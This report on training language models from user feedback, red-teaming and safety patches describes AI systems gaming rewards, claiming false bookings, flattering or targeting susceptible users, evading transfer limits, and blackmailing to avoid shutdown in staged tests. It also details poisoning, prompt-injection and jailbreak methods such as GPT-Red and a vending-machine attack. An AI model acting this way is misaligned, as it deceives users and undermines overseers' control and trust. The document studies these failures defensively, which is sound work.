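Developers can also infer approval from what users do. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains its Composer model on customers' live sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests for regressions, and releases the new version. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained, which lowers the risk of over-optimisation.

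In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains without published margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the training rewarded, so they show that the method improved roughly what it was meant to improve, but not whether the code had fewer bugs a month later.

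Composer learned two ways to game the reward. The first was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Training therefore made Composer's behaviour less likely when it failed a hard task with valid calls, but had no effect when it failed after an invalid one, so invalid calls became relatively more common on these tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

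In the second hack, Composer avoided risky edits by asking questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Suppose an edit gets a reward of 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question gets 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success then averages −0.2, so asking a question is better. A clarifying question is often right, as with the ambiguous request for an Excel macro, but this reward favoured asking one before any risky edit, however clear the instructions. Composer's editing rate began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function, though it doesn't say how. With the invented numbers above, a penalty of 0.2 for each question would make an edit the better choice whenever its chance of success exceeded 40%.

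### Whether real users expose the gaming

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more opportunities to game its reward, but argue that real users make this harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

The argument is plausible for hacks that get in the user's way. A programmer who asks for an edit and receives a third unnecessary question will notice. But the company says its monitoring caught the excessive questions, and it doesn't credit users with finding the broken tool calls. Developers can also catch hacks by monitoring simulated training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated run in which the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments,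 or to use only the terminal. Staff monitoring the run saw this and added rewards to correct it.

The argument fails for hacks that please the user. Meta's users sent more hearts to the model that kept saying goodbye, and the team found the habit by reading replies. A release check based on predicted hearts would have passed that model with its best score. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well with real users in an A/B test, and OpenAI withdrew it because of objections that came after the full release. Cursor also says that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is correct, but it doesn't cover reward hacks, which are cases where the reward fails to capture what users want.

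Feedback can also arrive before a fault is found. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit can earn a full reward even if it contains a security flaw that stays hidden for months. With a new release every five hours, a fault that takes users two days to identify, as GPT-4o's did, could persist through nine or ten versions.

Purchases can be used as reward instead of ratings, but they don't show whether people later returned or regretted what they bought. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on logs from online shopping sessions that ended in a purchase. The agent earned a reward of 1 for ranking the purchased product first, 0.63 for ranking it second and 0.29 for ranking it tenth. If the agent in the logs had steered people towards particular products, the new agent would learn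 to recommend them too.

The team used customers' remarks differently. If a customer replied "too expensive" to a recommendation, the team gave that remark to a copy of the model and checked which tokens in the agent's original answer the copy rated more or less likely than the agent had. They then trained the agent towards the copy's probabilities. Unlike a missing purchase, the remark shows what was wrong with the recommendation.

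### Models that single out susceptible users

Averages across all users can hide a more serious problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from other language models simulating users. The chatbots started as ordinary safety-trained models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the team collected conversations with the latest version, then trained it to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

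When every simulated user rewarded the wrong behaviour, the chatbots learned it within a few rounds. A booking assistant whose booking tool always failed learned to claim that it had made the booking, because users could not see the error and rated the assistant lower when it admitted to one. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

Few real users would reward harmful advice, so the team made only a small share of the therapy users susceptible. The rest gave good ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the description of their character and gave harmful encouragement almost only to them. The description often hinted that they were gullible, but the result did not depend on that hint.

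Lambert's formula helps explain why being rare did not protect these users. It gives the best response to each prompt separately, regardless of how many people send other prompts. If a chatbot can tell two groups of users apart, it can get the most reward by treating them differently. Suppose sound advice gets a reward of 1 from 98% of users and 0 from the rest, and harmful advice gets the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice yields an average reward of 0.98, and tailoring the advice to each group raises it to 1, which would look like a slight improvement on a developer's dashboard.

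The obvious remedies only partly worked. The team mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each training round often reduced the bad behaviour, but the booking assistant became subtler. Instead of claiming false successes, it began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

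Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed most of this harmful behaviour. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores of harmful chatbots without making them much less harmful in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on these tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the training distribution. A developer could also break its ratings down by type of user and conversation, and examine any small group whose satisfaction rises much faster than the rest.

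The experiment by Williams and colleagues has clear limits. They designed situations in which harmful answers would earn high ratings, and they describe as unrealistic one of their other scenarios, in which users took bad advice and were then pleased with the results. Their largest model had 27 billion weights. For reasons of cost and ethics, they used simulated users, although Cheng and colleagues have since found that real people rate sycophantic advice more highly. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of users to behave as the simulated ones did. They also point out that a user's messages give a model a lot of information about that user, whereas it usually has no information about the paid labeller who will judge its answer.

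### The case for learning from conversations

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, argues for learning from user data because hired labellers judge isolated prompts and cannot represent the goals of millions of different people. In 26.5% of the user messages in the WildChat logs, users tried a request again and included some feedback on the previous answer.

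The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. In the first, the model rewrote an unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message, and training favoured the rewrite over the original. In the second, the model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scored them using a summary of that user's preferences drawn from earlier chats. Training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Ten people compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 50 conversation turns each, and preferred the trained models 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

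When the model was given users' feedback to regenerate answers, an automated judge preferred the resulting model's answers to ChatGPT's originals 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% without the feedback. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from ten.

Liu and colleagues had found little benefit in training on users' complaints. The results may differ because Jin and colleagues taught the model to prefer one answer to another, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly had it imitate new answers. Another possible reason is that Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor prompts and any rewrite that scored below the original. The first method gained 23.4 points over the original model in the automated comparison with this filter, but only 2.5 points without it.

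That result qualifies the case for user data, because the raw remarks helped little until reward models had filtered the rewrites they inspired. The first method therefore uses reactions more as hints for rewriting responses than as the reward, and the filtering passes on any biases in the reward models. The second method uses no user ratings, only a model's estimate of what each person would like.

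The experiments also used old logs of WildChat users talking to ChatGPT. The team replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so a complaint might refer to a fault that the new answer didn't have. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a live loop, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations. A live loop would also create the incentives that Williams and colleagues studied. A summary of a user's preferences helps a model skip explanations that an expert doesn't need, but it could also help the model identify who responds well to flattery.

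### False and malicious ratings

Users can give dishonest ratings. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, measured the effect on a small classifier that learned from users' labels whether a message was safe. It misclassified 4% of test messages when users were honest, and 31% when half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

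The team compared several defences. Most of them start by training a model on part of the data and using it to predict the labels in the rest. Dropping each label that disagreed with the prediction reduced the error rate to 19%. It worked better to first drop everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then remove suspicious labels from the remaining users. This reduced the error rate to 12%, not far above the 8% that was possible with perfect knowledge of which labels were false. When all the users were honest, the same procedure raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

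No defence beat ordinary training against trolls who submitted only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21% against these trolls, and defences that judged users' trustworthiness raised it to between 28% and 38%. The classifier had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from, so it could not detect the false labels.

The trolls in these tests were artificial, but the team also examined 527 messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3. Paid reviewers judged 31% of them poor and 42% of those rude or inappropriate, so about one in eight of all the messages was rude or inappropriate. Here, too, a method that considered all of a user's messages found bad ones more accurately than one that considered each message alone.

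*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single attacker with an ordinary account, who could only write prompts and rate answers, could change what a seven-billion-parameter model treated as true. The team trained the model on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. In multiple-choice tests, the model then chose a false statement about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%, and false financial news about 81% of the time, up from 34%. When the team asked for code in the ordinary way, 60% of the programs contained the security flaw that the attacker had promoted. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem.

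Honest ratings did not weaken the attack much. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The honest ratings were about other subjects, so they did little to contradict the false ones. So a developer can't assume that a large user base makes a few hundred false ratings harmless.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to state an invented fact in its own words. With the usual number of false ratings, it went back to its original answers, and even with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000 it repeated the falsehood only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and the ratings only had to make it more common. Direct preference optimisation, another training method, also produced weaker effects. Hillel and colleagues tested small open models, and commercial developers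 may have protections that outsiders can't see.

The number of false ratings matters more than their share, so a developer can limit how many ratings on one subject it accepts from each account. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 100 false ratings would have to run 20 accounts. The limit also makes it harder to judge users by their record, because each account has only a few ratings to judge. For factual claims and code, it is safest to use ratings only to flag answers, and to check whether those answers are correct with a test or an expert.

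Another problem with judging users by how often they disagree with everyone else is that it relies on most people being right. If most users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up, the few who marked them down would look like trolls, and the filter would delete the ratings that the developer most needed.

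## Training on red-team attacks and attacking again

Red-teaming can find failures before they happen in use, whereas ratings and complaints reach a developer only afterwards. The developer trains the model to respond well to the attacks that worked, the red-teamers attack the new version, and any attacks that still work go into the next round of training. DeepMind ran this cycle with human raters when it trained Sparrow.

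Most of the research concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the model was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone inserts text meant to override the instructions the model should follow. A direct injection comes in a chat message, while an indirect one comes in an email, web page or file that an agent reads during a task.

Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, define the red-teamer's task as a search for the prompt x that produces the most harmful responses y on average:

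worst case = max over x of E[ harm(y) ]

Red-teamers look for the model's worst-case behavior, and training is meant to improve it. Nobody can try every prompt, so a search can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst attack found.

This method, called adversarial training, began with image classifiers in the mid-2010s. Several papers applied related ideas to language models in 2022. Diao and colleagues report that two of them, one by Perez and colleagues and one by Ganguli and colleagues, found that training on attacks made models much safer against similar ones. Later researchers cite a third, by Ziegler and colleagues, among others when they call reliable resistance to attack an unsolved problem.

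### People and programs as attackers

Human red-teamers add variety to the attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company recruits outside experts by scientific field, language and knowledge of regional politics, so that they notice problems its own staff would not think to look for. Staff then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, and turn the good examples into automated tests for later models. A campaign like this takes a long time and produces too few examples to be the only training data.

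Automated attackers can generate any number of examples, but they have tended to repeat known attacks or invent new ones that don't work. In 2024, OpenAI tried to correct this by rewarding an attacking model for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts.

Programs that attack models also need strict rules to make their attacks realistic. In one exercise at OpenAI, a model had instructions never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a program checked whether it obeyed. The attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. If a developer trained the model on that supposed failure, it might learn to refuse harmless requests in Chinese.

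In 2025, people were still better attackers than automated search. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked models with various defences. The participants collectively broke all of a subset of the scenarios, while an automated search broke 69% of that subset.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model that it trained to attack other models and does not release. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call its training the largest documented safety run for a language model, with about as much computation as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against many defenders, including OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. In self-play, the attacker and the defenders learn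 at the same time. One round of an indirect injection exercise works roughly as follows:

1. The training program picks a defender and gives it a task, such as researching a purchase online.
2. It picks a piece of outside text that the defender will read, such as a web page, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. Only its final version counts.
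4. Automated checks confirm that the attack stays within the rules, for instance that it changes only the assigned text. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender carries on with its task and meets the attack along the way.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack achieves the goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

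The defender is rewarded for finishing its task as well as for resisting attacks, which discourages overcaution. If it were rewarded only for resisting, it could learn to distrust every web page. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and did well on tests for over-refusal, but its announcement gives no figures for either.

For jailbreaks, a grader measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. GPT-Red has had more training on injections in text than on jailbreaks, images and long conversations, so its results are less informative about those three.

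Smaller experiments support the choice to let both sides learn. Defenders became more robust, and improved faster, when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than when they faced language models told to attack that never learned from the results. When the attacker faced only one defender, it often settled on a narrow type of attack. Against nine different defenders, it learned to probe for each defender's weaknesses, and an attack that beat one did not always work on the others.

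OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), explains that GPT-Red finished its own training before it generated the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on. GPT-5.6 could therefore adapt to GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red was never trained against GPT-5.6. A stricter test would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure the success rate again. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers for future models but has reported no result from such a test on GPT-5.6.

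### What each test kept out of training

OpenAI first tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in its own replica of a public indirect prompt injection competition. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those GPT-Red had trained on.

Practice against the target explains part of that lead. Without such practice, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers. With it, GPT-5.5 did much better, though still not as well as GPT-Red. People beat the automated search in the 2025 competition, which seems to contradict this result, but Nasr and colleagues credited people with every scenario that anyone in the group had broken, and their search program had nothing like GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think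 of scenarios or types of attack that it never tries.

The next table covers the main tests of GPT-5.6. In most of them, OpenAI changed the setting but kept GPT-Red as the attacker.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard indirect injections | The stronger half of a set of attacks, whole datasets, and all agentic coding tasks | GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
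| Replica of the competition | Scenarios and goals | GPT-Red, with practice against GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections | Environments | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Imitations of the model's reasoning | Not specified | A related attacker that specialised in them | Success fell from 94.8% on GPT-5.1 to 4.1% |
| Recorded attacks from the competition | The attacks themselves | People | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

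The fourth row covers attacks that use text resembling a model's private reasoning, so that the model mistakes an outsider's instruction for its own conclusion. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this type of attack. OpenAI's announcement gives the same improvement in round numbers, from over 95% to below 10%.

The model with the 0.05% failure rate also failed on up to nearly half of the attacks in the first row. OpenAI chose some of those attacks for their strength, and some of the apparent failures come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors. Even so, the gap shows how much a failure rate depends on which attacks a developer counts.

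The perfect score against human attacks is also less reassuring than it looks, because the competitors wrote those attacks for earlier models and nobody revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded.

OpenAI measured all of these figures itself. According to the system card for GPT-5.6, outside testers also looked for gaps in the model's safeguards, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for jailbreaks that work on many requests. That work could reveal weaknesses that GPT-Red missed, but it does not independently confirm the figures in the table.

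### From one attempt to thousands

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P( at least one success ) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.0005 of succeeding, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9995^1,000, or 39%. The table compares this with a 4% success rate, slightly above what GPT-Red achieved in the replica of the competition.

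| Attempts | Chance of success at 0.05% per attempt | Chance of success at 4% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 34% |
| 100 | 5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a model is used in 2,000 kinds of situation equally often, and an attack always works in one of them and never in the rest. The average success rate is 0.05%, as in OpenAI's test. Repeating the attack in a safe situation will never work, but anyone who finds the weak one will succeed every time and can tell others about it. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their tenth attempt may be much better than their first.

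An attacker can target thousands of agents with a single indirect injection. If 10,000 agents read a web page with a hidden instruction and 4% obeyed it, the attack would succeed 400 times. The real number might be lower, because OpenAI ran its replica of the competition without the additional safeguards its products have, and most attackers are weaker than GPT-Red.

Attackers can also practise without the victim noticing. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first tested messages on a simulation, then used what it had learned against the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a product worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. A limit on failed attempts against the real agent would not have affected the practice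 runs.

### Attacks unlike those in training

Diao and colleagues measured how far the benefits of such training extend. They had a language model write harmful requests from the viewpoint of varied characters, such as engineers and pharmacists, and kept the requests most likely to succeed. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 of these prompts paired with refusals. To limit over-refusal, they also included 7,000 ordinary instructions.

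| Test prompts | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts from the same generator | 70.37% | 0.37% |
| ReNeLLM, which hides requests inside other tasks | 44.55% | 19.35% |
| BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions | 1.57% | 0.14% |
| CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code | 2.56% | 3.66% |

After the training, only about three of 820 prompts from the original generator worked. The success rate of ReNeLLM's prompts fell by more than half, so the model had learned something that applied to an unfamiliar type of attack, but almost one in five still worked. CodeChameleon's prompts succeeded slightly more often than before. A developer who tested only with the original generator would have thought the problem was almost solved.

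All the prompts in these tests were fixed in advance. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, studied what happens when attackers adapt to a defence. They took 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, and chose an attack method to suit each one. Their automated attacks proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to improve the next prompt, with no tight limit on computation. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

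Three of the 12 defences trained models on examples of attacks. Against one of them, MetaSecAlign, attacks succeeded 2% of the time with a standard set of injections and 96% of the time with the adaptive search. The other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, failed in every case the team tested. The higher rates are for attackers who could refine their prompts over many queries, so they aren't comparable with GPT-Red's 0.05% per attempt.

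Nasr and colleagues point out that research on image classifiers found the same result years earlier. Training against a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. Classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when researchers kept searching for new attacks on the current model during training, and only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

GPT-Red's self-play is a response to this criticism, and Milad Nasr is an author of both papers. During self-play, GPT-Red keeps looking for new attacks as its opponents improve. GPT-5.6 got only part of this benefit because the attacker that supplied its training examples had stopped learning. GPT-5.6's results on unfamiliar coding tasks and scenarios are still better evidence of general resistance than a low score on a fixed benchmark. But they don't show how well it resists a determined attacker whose methods differ from GPT-Red's, which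 is the case Nasr and colleagues studied.

### Repairing after the first successful attack

If some attacks will always get through, a developer can try to limit how long each one keeps working. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Rapid Response* with six known types of jailbreak, assuming that the developer had seen just one successful example of each. They had a language model generate up to 1,000 variations on each example, with different harmful requests in the same style, and used these to retrain a filter that screened prompts before they reached the main model.

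The retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. The team also modified the attacks, as an attacker might after the first repair, and the success rate of these versions fell by a factor of more than 15. Across both test sets, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded after the filter trained on variations of the original examples, compared with 12% after it trained only on repeated copies. The retrained filter blocked few additional harmless prompts.

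In another repair, a model wrote text-matching rules to catch the examples. These rules also did well against new attacks of the same types, but much worse against the modified versions. A developer choosing between quick repairs can therefore learn more by testing them on modified attacks than by testing them again on the original kind.

These modified attacks still belonged to the six types that the developer had seen, and Peng and colleagues did not test the filter on an entirely new type. They warn that attackers who know how the repair works may design attacks to get around it. Their method changes a filter rather than the model's weights.

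The approach depends on finding the first successful attack quickly. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful response once the model has sent it. They also note that rapid repair suits failures that each do little damage. If a single answer could help someone cause a disaster, repairing the filter the next day would be too late.

### What the cycle can promise

Each round of attack and training can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for one success. When the imitations of a model's reasoning worked 94.8% of the time, one attempt was usually enough. At a success rate of 4.1%, an attacker needs about 24 attempts on average, and at 0.05%, 2,000. Many attackers will give up before then, and repeated attempts on a live service give its monitoring more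 chances to catch them. Developers also widen the protection by adding tasks, tools and types of attack to the training. OpenAI says that it will keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 after release, and that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again.

Nasr and colleagues ignored how much time and money an attack would take, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their results therefore don't show that the defences were useless against someone with little time or money. They say that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, but argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in a day, since a well-funded attacker can afford that.

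Repeating the cycle, however many times, does not cap the harm that an undiscovered attack could do. When a search finds no successful attack, the model may be robust or the attacker may not have been good enough, and GPT-Red found weaknesses in models that had passed earlier tests. An agent that can transfer money or delete records therefore needs protection that still works when the model is fooled, such as a spending limit or a person's approval before it acts.

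## Whether training on examples changes the disposition behind them

A developer who trains a model on a reported failure usually hopes to fix every failure of that kind, including those nobody has reported. To do that, training has to change the disposition behind the failure, meaning the tendency that produces it in many situations. The usual test is to train on one kind of situation and measure behaviour in another that looks quite different. If misconduct falls in both, the model has learned more than a response to familiar prompts.

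### The argument against patching

Some AI theorists expect patches to fail this test. Their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can list all the situations that a model will meet.
2. Training on examples corrects behaviour only in situations close to those examples.
3. When a correction takes away a capable optimiser's best option, the optimiser moves to the most similar option that is still open.

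If all three are true, a patch repairs a small part of the failure class and pushes the rest into new forms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, called the substitute in the third premise the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes a system that rates action X as the best available. Its developer adds a penalty intended to rule out X and everything like it. The next-best action may then be X′, which is as close to X as possible without triggering the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post, adds that X′ may be just as dangerous, and that the system probably chose X because X earned a high reward.

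Lambert's formula for the best policy shows how this could happen in training. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier $2,000, but the bank limits each transfer to $1,000 and forbids splitting a payment to get around the limit. The training reward is 1 for sending the whole sum at once, 0.98 for sending it in two halves, and 0.6 for reporting that the limit prevents the payment. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that takes each action equally often, the best policy sends the whole sum 54% of the time, splits it 45% of the time, and reports the problem 1% of the time.

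After a complaint, the developer deducts 1 from the reward for oversized transfers. The best policy now makes no oversized transfers. It splits the payment 98% of the time, which still breaks the bank's rules, and reports the problem 2% of the time. The agent's rate of rule-breaking falls from 99% to 98%.

The premise that no one can list every situation is hard to dispute. If situations differed in only 50 yes-or-no respects, there would be about 1.1 quadrillion of them, and a billion training examples would cover fewer than one in a million. But a child learns to add without seeing every possible sum. The missing cases matter only if training fails to carry over to them, which has to be tested by experiment.

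### Where safety training has stopped short

Plenty of evidence shows that the restraint a model learns from training examples can fail to carry over to new situations. Pretraining gives a model a very wide range of abilities, while safety training covers a much narrower range of situations. Researchers call it mismatched generalisation when an ability extends to a new setting but the restraint doesn't. GPT-4 accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused in English, which fits this description.

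Tools create a larger mismatch. The bank limit in the example above comes from *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026). The experiment gave two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the same requests and rules with and without a tool for making transfers. Without the tool, Llama never recommended breaking the rules, and Mistral did so in at most 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. With the tool, Llama broke or tried to break them in 63% of plain requests. When the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment, the rate was 85% for Llama and 76% for Mistral. In one example, one of the models refused in text to send $2,000, but with the tool it proposed and made two transfers of $1,000.

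The two conditions are not quite comparable, because a model without tools can break the rules only by giving bad advice. Mistral also obeyed the rules in every plain request, so access to a tool was not enough to cause violations. Both models are old and the experiment covered only one task, but it does show that a model's refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do when it can act.

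Safety training can also be shallow enough that a little further training removes it. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Training on harmless examples can also weaken safety. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries, the share of harmful requests it accepted rose from 0% to 15.4%. With a later method by Qi and colleagues, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the first tokens of a response, the share rose only to 3.3%. This suggests that refusal depends heavily on the opening words of a response, so a model that doesn't begin by refusing may go on to help.

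### Near-copies of a failed test

The most detailed evidence on what makes a correction generalize beyond its training examples comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a simulation where each managed a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In the version with the strongest pressures, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic had deliberately removed the honest alternatives, for example by making the chief executive unreachable. It knew of no case of a model blackmailing someone this way in real use.

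Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the company repaired this failure. They considered whether training had accidentally encouraged such behaviour, and concluded that a gap in training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tool use. They think that in a situation this training did not cover, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

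The obvious fix was to train on situations like the test. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the model declined to use them, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on those responses. The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct in three staged tests: blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

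| Training data | Approximate size | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests in which the model declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with better reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of near-copies with better reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in situations close to the relevant one removed less than a third of the misconduct. To improve the examples, the team added an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote its responses, then deleted it before training. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about its role, acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to people.

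The responses differed mainly in how they explained the decision. In one ordinary example, an AI that inspects ships declined to sabotage a rival system, but spent most of its answer on its goals and the rival's faults. In an example written under the added instruction, an AI declined to falsify performance data and explained that this would be deceptive. It planned instead to document the problem, argue openly against the flawed measure, and use proper channels. The model declined to misbehave in both sets, so the action alone cannot explain the difference between 15% and 3%. Nor can the amount of data, since the results were similar when the team cut every set to 8,000 transcripts.

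Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting responses with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even less well than just checking that the model had declined. They believe the preference model shared Claude's poor sense of how to behave in such situations. A developer who uses an existing reward model to choose corrective examples can therefore reproduce the poor judgment that caused the failure.

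### Advice to someone else

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the premise that training works only in situations similar to its examples. In this dataset, a user has a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI only gives advice. In one conversation, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network without staff approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why that decision needs other people, and suggests allowing immediate automatic responses only where they do little damage and are easy to reverse.

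Training on 3 million tokens of advice conversations reduced misconduct by an AI agent as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the staged tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the models compared on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated audit. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on situations like the staged tests did not reduce misconduct in their held-out audits.

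Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on near-copies. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison supports the experiment but is not a controlled test. It also shows the danger of training on a test, because Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score was no longer a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

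The advice worked only when it was very good. Claude wrote a first response with relevant guidance in its prompt. It then reviewed the conversation alongside a section of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave) and rewrote the response to fit that section better. Without this rewrite, the misconduct rate rose from about 1% to 19%, which was hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

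Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. Their ablation supports the slightly weaker claim that rewriting the responses mattered, since the rewriting could have changed their tone, thoroughness and practical suggestions as well as their reasons. A stricter test would keep the advice the same and remove only the explanation. The team had turned off the model's private reasoning in all these datasets, so the reasoning here is the explanation that the user sees.

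### Documents, stories and unused tools

If Claude had fallen back on how AIs behave in stories, training on stories in which AIs behave better might change its default behavior. The team tested this by training a base model on generated documents before teaching it to chat. Some documents resembled blog posts, podcast transcripts and student essays about the constitution. Others were stories in which an AI behaved well, often in ordinary situations such as a difficult conversation. The stories were not about blackmail, and many narrated the AI's thoughts as well as its actions.

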